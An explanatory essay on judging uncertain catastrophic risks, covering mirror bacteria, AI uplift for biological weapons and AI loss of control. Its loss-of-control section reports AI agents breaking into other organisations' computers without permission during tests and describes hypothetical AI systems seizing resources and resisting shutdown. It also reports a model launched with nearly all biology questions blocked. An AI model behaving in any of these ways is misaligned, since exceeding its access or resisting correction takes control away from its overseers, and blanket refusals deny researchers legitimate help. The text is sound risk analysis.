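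The United States has gone furthest in its rules. A footnote in its July 2026 policy on high-risk research includes the "creation of mirror organisms" in the dangerous gain-of-function work that federal money may not support. The footnote classes this as research that makes a biological agent more harmful, a category that fits poorly because mirror organisms do not exist yet. The US Government acknowledged in the policy that stopping all such research would take further legislation. Universities that receive federal money must report dangerous work they fund from other sources, but institutions without federal funding are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. A wealthy private backer could therefore still pay for the creation of mirror organisms in the United States, and no binding worldwide ban exists.

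### Imminent and urgent

A harm is imminent if it could happen soon, while a measure is urgent if delaying it would make it much less effective or much more expensive. Rain due in ten minutes is imminent, but closing the window isn't urgent yet because it takes only a few seconds. In early 2025, the possible impact of the asteroid 2024 YR4 was almost eight years away, but observing it was urgent because space agencies had only a few months before it faded from view.

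The announcements of the mirror-life warning distinguished how soon the threat might arrive from whether action was needed. Stanford University (2024) said in a single sentence that mirror organisms were not imminent and that there was a call not to pursue them at all. JCVI, the research institute of co-author Craig Venter, also said that any threat was not imminent. Someone who read only that the threat was not imminent might conclude that governments could wait ten years to act.

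At the National Academies workshop, Romy Chakraborty argued that it was premature to identify measures to reduce the risk. Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, suggested that natural barriers might stop progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. If they are right, early rules could restrict the wrong research or prove unnecessary. Rules written years before a technology exists are also likely to need rewriting.

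The answer to Chakraborty is that waiting also carries risks, which rise steeply once someone makes a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues considered designs that would make the bacterium depend on a substance found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and a malicious person could remove it with comparatively little effort. Other people could also copy the method. Prevention therefore has to take effect before the first mirror bacterium exists, and probably at one of the earlier steps that make creating one feasible.

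A ban is also least disruptive while nobody depends on the work. At present it would close no factory and end no known research programme. In ten years there might be companies with investors, patents and staff, and they would have reasons to argue that the danger was exaggerated. How early governments need to begin also depends on the lead time, which here includes the time they take to agree on rules.

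This reasoning does not make every measure urgent. Forbidding the creation of mirror bacteria sacrifices almost nothing now and becomes harder later, so there is little to gain by waiting. Restricting work on a mirror ribosome would give up real benefits today, and better evidence about how dangerous it would be may emerge. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund proposed a middle course for such cases, in which researchers agree in advance on milestones where they will stop and review the evidence. That would only work if the milestones came early enough and laboratories in every country respected them.

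### Evidence that would change the estimates

The clearest sign that mirror bacteria were getting closer would be an ordinary bacterium built entirely from non-living parts, which no one had made when the warning appeared. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times noted that it is neither mirror life nor alive in the usual sense.

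Such a result shortens the estimate only if it came earlier than forecasters expected, because "at least a decade" already assumed a decade of progress. SpudCell is some evidence that scientists can integrate the parts of a cell, the step they had least experience with, but nobody has published a revised range based on it. A working mirror ribosome would be more direct evidence, as would a sharp fall in the cost of large mirror molecules, which would also let more groups try.

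Some changes outside biology would also matter. If a government or company announced that it wanted to build mirror life, the range of 10 to 30 years would become a forecast of actual events rather than an estimate of what could be done with enough funding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that AI more powerful than any then available could considerably shorten the time needed. Because this is a prediction about future systems, it should change the estimate less than a laboratory result would.

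The estimate of severity depends on different evidence. Strong immune responses to mirror components in several kinds of animal would make the worst outcomes less plausible, especially if the responses came quickly. Ecologists could also look for predators that can digest mirror material, or test how well ordinary bacteria compete in soil when they can use only nutrients without handedness. Reassuring results would lower the estimate of harm without changing the estimated date, whereas SpudCell changed at most the date.

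Detection would help in a more limited way. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. An early alarm could help doctors and farmers protect particular places, but according to Adamala and colleagues, it would not let anyone remove mirror bacteria that had already spread in the wild.

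## AI and biological weapons: acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

Scientists worried about mirror bacteria expect to have years to debate them. AI developers often plan to release a model within weeks of finishing its training, so they must decide much faster whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, began adding safeguards because they could not rule out this danger, although nobody had good evidence of how likely it was.

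They mostly had in mind a scenario in which someone with little training uses a chatbot's advice to produce a known pathogen and then releases it. That takes intent, materials, practical skill and a pathogen that spreads, so the probability of the scenario depends on the probability of each, as it did for the flu laboratories. AI can make only some of them more likely. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more people can do with AI than without it, usually compared with people who have only the internet.

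### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a dangerous ability that, once a model has it, requires the developer to apply particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities as one of three categories the company tracks. A model reaches the "High" level in this category if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had a similar threshold for models that could help people who have a basic scientific education cause such harm, and it called the matching safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as measures to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and to prevent the theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

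These thresholds are based on what a model makes feasible. They don't account for how many people want such a weapon or how often an attempt would succeed, so a model could cross one even if a catastrophe remained very unlikely.

Tests before a release can show that a model has a dangerous capability, show that it lacks it, or leave the question open. Companies used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology exams as evidence that they lacked it, but by early 2025 that argument no longer worked. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, but it means the company loses its easiest evidence that the model can't. Companies then had to decide how to treat a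 model when tests left the question open.

### From "treat as" to "judge"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" and saying it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached the threshold differs from one that the company treats as if it had. Users get the same safeguards either way, but in the second case the company has decided to apply them without finding that the model reached the threshold.

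Anthropic had some evidence from a test in which it gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, according to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026). Participants who used Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Writing a plan is far short of producing a weapon, but after this result Anthropic felt it could not rule out that the model could give novices real help. In its announcement, Anthropic noted that its policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard "than we are sure is needed".

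OpenAI took the same step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, though it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Fortune (2025) reported that the High rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

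*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities, yet it was the first product that OpenAI classified as High in biology. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous, but now its argument depended on the safeguards working.

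Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* ones. Anthropic's wording on both changed over the summer:

| Model and date | Known weapons (CB-1) | New weapons (CB-2) |
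|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | "Treat" the model as having the capability | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | "Treat" the model as having the capability | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | "Judge" that the model has the capability | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |

In the September card, Anthropic replaced a precautionary judgment with a finding, at least for known weapons. The company kept the same biological safeguards for Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, so the change could not be seen from the safeguards alone.

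In the June card, which covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not reached CB-2. These judgments can both be true because of how CB-2 is defined. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold had earlier referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that a later version of the policy required a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but "not crossed" is less reassuring under the newer wording than it would have been under the older one.

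Crossing a threshold also doesn't mean that catastrophe is likely. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably reached CB-1 yet considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible".

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks working alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet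 alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but even this fell just short of statistical significance among all participants.

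Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made success about a quarter less likely, or more than two and a half times as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

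The trial doesn't show that the models were safe. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

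But the trial doesn't show danger either. The estimate of 1.42 is compatible with no effect, and someone who gets through more of the steps with help may still not finish. The organisers also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The results are more informative about the absolute success rate than about the ratio. With 4 successes among 77 people, the true rate with AI was probably between 1% and 13%, so most novices would have failed with or without help.

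The trial also did not test people who already have training. Último Segundo reports that in 2026 Anthropic stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. Righetti, who helped run the trial, wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, though he expects these studies to be much harder to run.

### What newer models change

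Chatbots have improved since the summer of 2025, and how much that matters depends on why the novices failed. Better advice might help a great deal if the advice they got was wrong, but it won't help much if they failed because laboratory work takes hands-on practice.

There is now some evidence for the second explanation. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They looked at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting it right, of whom only 12 went on to complete the task in the laboratory, a success rate of 21%. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate of the practical work may therefore have been as high as 41%. (The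 29 were perhaps more able than the rest, in which case better plans would help the others less.)

Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and predicted that future trials could find more uplift. Better answers are easiest to demonstrate on computer tasks, where the uplift is already large. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biological problems that required no laboratory work.

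There is little evidence from newer models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with the help of either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival that was already available. The novices did no laboratory work. Reflection concluded that, given the small sample and a significant outlier, "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But a small sample with an outlier makes it hard to tell how much a model helps, so it is weak grounds for concluding that the model doesn't help. Reflection says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

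### How likely is an AI-enabled epidemic?

Estimating the probability that an AI capability will lead to catastrophe requires estimating the other steps involved. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this with historical cases and expert judgment. It considers AI that improves attackers' planning and adds ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the expected loss would be about 10,000 deaths a year. All the forecasts behind these figures were highly uncertain.

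The novice trial allows a rough comparison. If the true completion rate without AI was 6.6%, a ten-point rise would make it 16.6%. The chance that 4 or fewer of the 77 people using AI would succeed would then be about one in 400. So mid-2025 models probably did not cause a rise that large on the trial's tasks, which were simpler than a complete project. A smaller rise could easily have been missed.

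In 2025, before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting by early 2026.

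Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and the non-profit SecureBio ran the comparison in April 2025, a few months after the survey, o3 matched the virologists.

A forecast can be badly wrong about time while its conditional probability is still right. Suppose a forecaster thought AI had a 5% chance of passing the test by early 2026. With the medians above, the probability of an epidemic if AI did not pass would be about 0.24%, because the two cases have to add up to the overall figure, as in the collider formula: 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% is about 0.3%. Once AI passes the test, the forecaster's estimate should rise to 1.5%, even though they have not changed their mind about how dangerous such AI would be. The mistake was in the 5%. (The medians come from a group, so they need not fit together exactly like one person's beliefs.)

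The conditional probability may be wrong too. People who imagined AI matching virologists in the 2030s may have assumed it would also guide beginners well. The models in the novice trial included o3, but beginners who used them did no better on the main outcome than those who didn't. Passing the test seems to have been a weaker sign of practical help than some of the experts expected.

A later survey gives another reason for doubt. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people in the months after o3 matched the virologists. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. If everyone had known about o3 and accepted the earlier conditional estimate, their median estimate of the risk should have been near 1.5%. It was 0.3%, even though the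 question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the two surveys asked different people, and some of the 77 may have expected safeguards to keep the risk down. In the 2025 study, the experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but only 0.4% if developers also protected models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

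Before learning the trial's results, the 77 forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. The actual results surprised most of them, and virologists' forecasts were the furthest off. Among the 65 who answered again, the median probability of an outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. This is a sensible way to use a trial that is inconclusive about the danger, because the forecasters adjusted their estimate slightly in line with the evidence and said in advance what would lead them to raise it.

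### The case for acting early

The main argument for a precautionary threshold is that safeguards and trials both take a long time to prepare. Righetti reports that the recent filters for chemical and biological content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The novice trial took four people more than a year to set up, and developers launched four new leading models while it was running. A company that waited for a trial to show danger before starting work on safeguards would have a dangerous model in public use without them. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2025, saying that adopting its protections early let it test and refine them before it needed them.

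The forecasting study strengthens this argument. Someone who trusted the experts' dates in early 2025 could reasonably have put off building safeguards for several years, but o3 would have made that plan obsolete within months. When estimates of imminence are this unreliable, preparing early helps protect against a danger that arrives sooner than predicted.

Unnecessary safeguards are also an easier mistake to correct than missing ones, because a company can relax safeguards but cannot undo an epidemic. For this reason, *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing the High classification without definitive evidence. The argument doesn't require a high probability of harm. Anthropic itself describes AI and biology as a matter of low probability and high impact, according to Último Segundo.

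The argument is even stronger for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, but it can't do this once the weights are public. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, but only for releases that a company can meaningfully reverse.

Precaution still has drawbacks, mostly for biologists. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that a "sometimes comically" broad range of questions sent users to an older model. If that delays research on vaccines or treatments, people may die as a result, though nobody has published an estimate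 of how many.

### Can "cannot rule out" ever be withdrawn?

Critics can fairly object that a company can never finish ruling out a danger. Exams no longer help once models beat the experts. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, and by the time a trial has put a limit on it, the developer has released a better model. The precaution therefore tends to spread to later models. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about lacking "definitive evidence" for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first model in OpenAI's Instant series to be treated as High. A company that does reach a firmer conclusion may find that the danger is real, as Anthropic did in September.

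The objection had more force when there was less evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research of the time and found it new, often speculative and limited in its methods. If developers had acted only because no one had proved their models harmless, they would have been making what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument. By mid-2025, models had outscored most virologists on an exam, and novices had done better with AI in a planning exercise. These results are positive evidence for one link in the chain. They fall far short of showing that an epidemic is likely, but the worry no longer rests only on the fact that nobody has disproved it.

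Anthropic could be right to prepare for the next model even if the probability of harm is low today. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the net effect of chatbots such as Claude on present biological risk "relatively limited", according to Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on a New York Times analysis. The report adds that the effect may change as developers improve models designed specifically for biology.

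Developers could make the precaution easier to withdraw by saying beforehand how much uplift would matter and how certain they need to be that the uplift is smaller than that. A company might, for instance, promise to relax its safeguards if a trial showed with 95% confidence that its model raised novices' completion rate by less than five percentage points. If about 6% of novices finish with or without AI, a trial would need nearly 800 people to have a 90% chance of showing this, according to a standard formula. That is about five times as many as took part in the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such studies is a bigger obstacle than the money.

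Anthropic has moved some way from simple yes-or-no thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* now provides for regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". If those reports give a probability for a stated harm over a stated period, outsiders will be able to compare it with later evidence and argue that the estimate should be lower. They cannot do that when the company says only that it is unable to rule something out.

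## Loss of control of AI: a dispute in which all four questions are mixed

The scenario that AI researchers call loss of control, unlike a biological attack aided by a chatbot, doesn't require anyone to want the harm. In this scenario, developers build AI systems that plan and act on their own at least as well as people do, but the systems' goals differ from what the developers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and no danger of being switched off, so the systems gather resources and resist correction. People try to stop them too late, and either everyone dies or people survive but have no further say in their future.

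Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this requires neither consciousness nor hatred. Suppose a company tells a system to keep the company's profits rising. The system then has a reason to prevent its shutdown, even if it does not value its own survival, because it cannot raise profits while it is off.

Public arguments about this scenario are hard to follow because one speaker talks about how bad it would be, another about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and a third about how unlikely it all sounds. They often treat their answers as if they conflicted, even though they are answering different questions.

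### Can it happen?

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known version of the argument in 2022. As Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it, if people build highly capable systems that pursue goals, and those goals conflict with human interests, then gaining control of resources may be a good strategy for the systems. Because the argument is conditional, it does not imply that every capable AI would seek power.

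In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defends the first of those conditions. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as a human expert at basically any mental task, and superintelligence as a system that exceeds that level. He argues that neither "can be ruled out", which on its own is the loosest sense of "possible", but he also gives positive reasons. Computers already beat people at many specialised tasks, their abilities have grown for decades, and nothing in science suggests that human intelligence is the upper limit. He adds that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what its developers intend. This shows that a safeguard is missing, but not how often its absence would lead to disaster.

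Sceptics mostly accept that the scenario is possible. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, calls extinction by a rogue superintelligence "not an impossibility" but "extremely unlikely". It points out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system could do without people only if machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to stop, which the essay calls a checkpoint.

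Others have made the same point more bluntly. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt had come to see AI as an existential risk, though mainly through malicious use.)

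Swoboda and colleagues reply that the value of the checkpoints depends on whether they come before or after someone builds a superintelligence. Afterwards, a system much better than people at planning and persuasion might earn money on financial markets, manipulate the people who supply it, or hide what it is doing. Before then, people do have a real choice. That makes the catastrophe avoidable, but the probability that people will avoid it depends on how strongly companies and governments feel pushed to keep up with their competitors.

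Some evidence about the early steps came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers without permission during tests. The incidents show that an agent can go well beyond what anyone authorised and that a leading company's safeguards can fail to prevent it. METR, which investigated one of the incidents, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored, which fits the claim that harm doesn't require hostility. OpenAI also took about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, which counts against the assumption that people would notice at once.

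The incidents are much weaker evidence about the later steps. Sienicki and Sienicki list the conditions for an autonomous catastrophe as capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The agents had some autonomy, some access and weak safeguards. As far as the companies have reported, people could still stop them once they knew what was happening, so the incidents don't demonstrate persistence against determined opposition, let alone the ability to take over an economy. We also can't calculate an accident rate from them without knowing how many times companies had run such agents without incident and how many incidents nobody noticed.

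### What would count as doom?

People often call the feared outcome an "existential catastrophe" or "doom", but they disagree about what these terms cover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes. The first is human extinction. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it, though people might still live in comfort.

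Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, draw the line elsewhere, and Swoboda and colleagues count only extinction. The same future can therefore be doom to one author and survival to another:

| Outcome | Swoboda and colleagues | Cappelen and colleagues | Sienicki and Sienicki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Doom | Doom | Doom |
| The population is drastically smaller for thousands of years | Not doom | Doom | Doom if civilisation can never recover |
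| People can no longer make meaningful choices | Not doom | Doom | Doom if permanent |
| AI systems hold political power, but people keep much of their personal freedom | Not doom | Not doom | Doom if permanent |

Cappelen and colleagues call the last row "loss of control", as many people would, but they leave it out of their estimate of the risk.

A disaster from which humanity recovers is less severe than all of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects around 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never regain its potential. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and banks across a continent might be catastrophic in this sense, but evidence that AI could cause one would not be evidence that it could cause an existential disaster.

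As with nuclear winter, a claim that AI would cause extinction needs its own argument for why nobody anywhere would survive. That argument is easier to make for AI because a capable system with a reason to remove people might search for survivors, unlike the smoke in a nuclear winter. Someone would still have to argue that the system had such a reason and the means to act on it.

Disempowerment could happen without any disaster. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another because AI systems made better ones, until nobody could take the decisions back. Delegation would not be disempowerment if people could still replace the systems or change the arrangement. An argument for this outcome therefore has to explain how people would permanently lose those options, but not how anyone would die.

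### What "p(doom)" leaves out

In conversations about AI, "p(doom)" means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. People usually give it as a bare percentage, without specifying the kind of doom, the period, or the conditions. Often they also don't say whether the cause would be a system that escapes control or a person who misuses one.

Two people who both put the risk from AI at 10% may be estimating different things. Suppose the first means the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the second means the probability that people will permanently lose influence over their future, at any date, if someone builds AGI. If the second person thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone ever builds AGI, and that this loss couldn't happen without AGI, their overall probability is 5%, for a milder outcome than extinction and over an unlimited period.

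A p(doom) can also depend on how people respond to the danger. Someone might give 10% if companies carry on as they are and 2% if governments impose strict controls. A single figure then combines a judgment about the technology with a forecast about politics. If a high estimate led governments to act and no catastrophe followed, that would not show the estimate had been wrong.

### The case against using the numbers

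Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on any such estimate. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, reasoning from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good record of forecasting.

Estimating a probability by counting requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers can use accidents among drivers in the same city. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of one.

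Astronomers can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and politics. Some researchers estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this comparison far weaker than those about asteroids. Such estimates also don't show whether people would lose control of AGI.

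What remains is personal judgment, and it varies enormously. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 were:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near zero | 0.38% | 1% |

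A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times smaller. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

A good forecasting record doesn't show whom to believe, because ordinary forecasts barely test judgment about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first except that they never give a probability below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the two forecast different sets of events, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy.

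They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the higher end of their range. Nobody has measured the size of any resulting bias.

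### The case for estimating anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a probability estimate that nobody can justify, though not to forecasting as research or as a help to private decisions. This is a strong point against anyone who quotes a p(doom) as if it were a measurement.

This objection is weaker as an argument against making estimates at all. A government that ignores the danger is acting as if the probability were small, whether or not it writes a figure down. A written estimate at least lets other people look for the assumption they disagree with.

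Cappelen and colleagues try to make the assumptions visible by asking how humanity might survive. They consider four "survival stories". Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If someone builds it anyway, its goals might not lead it to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

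P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban | no barrier) × P(alignment fails | no barrier or ban) × P(oversight fails | everything else has failed)

They see a difficulty with each story. AI has kept improving as companies spend more on it. A ban would require every country to give up the benefits of a technology its rivals also want. Powerful systems might compete with people for resources and object to our plans to control them. Oversight would have to work for a very long time against systems that keep getting more capable.

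They then work out what different people should believe:

| Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
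| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ by only a factor of nine. Their chances of survival differ much less, at about 34% and 99.99%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures as overconfident and conclude that the probability of doom is at least 5% or so. For example, someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75% to keep the probability of doom below 5%.

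This is useful for checking whether one person's beliefs fit together, but the 5% is less reliable than it looks because the result can depend on how many stories there are. A person with no idea about a story may well give it a 50% chance, in which case three stories give 12.5% and five give about 3%. Richards and colleagues could say that their checkpoints deserve a separate row, while Cappelen and colleagues could say that oversight already includes them, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which is right.

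Cappelen and colleagues have in mind a period of a few thousand years. If a risk of 6.25% were spread evenly over 3,000 years, the risk in the next hundred would be only about 0.2%. If the danger is concentrated in the first decades after someone builds very powerful AI, nearly all of the 6.25% could fall within the next hundred years. Comparing their result directly with the tournament's figures for 2100 would therefore be a mistake, especially because the tournament asked only about extinction.

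More recent surveys have focused on what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Among experts, 57.5% forecast a positive effect, as did 69.8% of superforecasters but only 42% of the public. These answers are weak evidence of how likely respondents think a catastrophe is, because someone who expects AI to be good for the country can still believe there is a 5% chance of disaster.

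### When could it come?

The same panel gave dates for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

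The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives, so its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is below 50%. Multiplying by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. (This treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs.) Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

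The panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress in the near future. In April and May the experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. But progress on software tasks can be faster than progress in other occupations, so this is only modest evidence against the 2050 forecast.

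The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a narrower milestone much sooner. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is about an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group's simplest method starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

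months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

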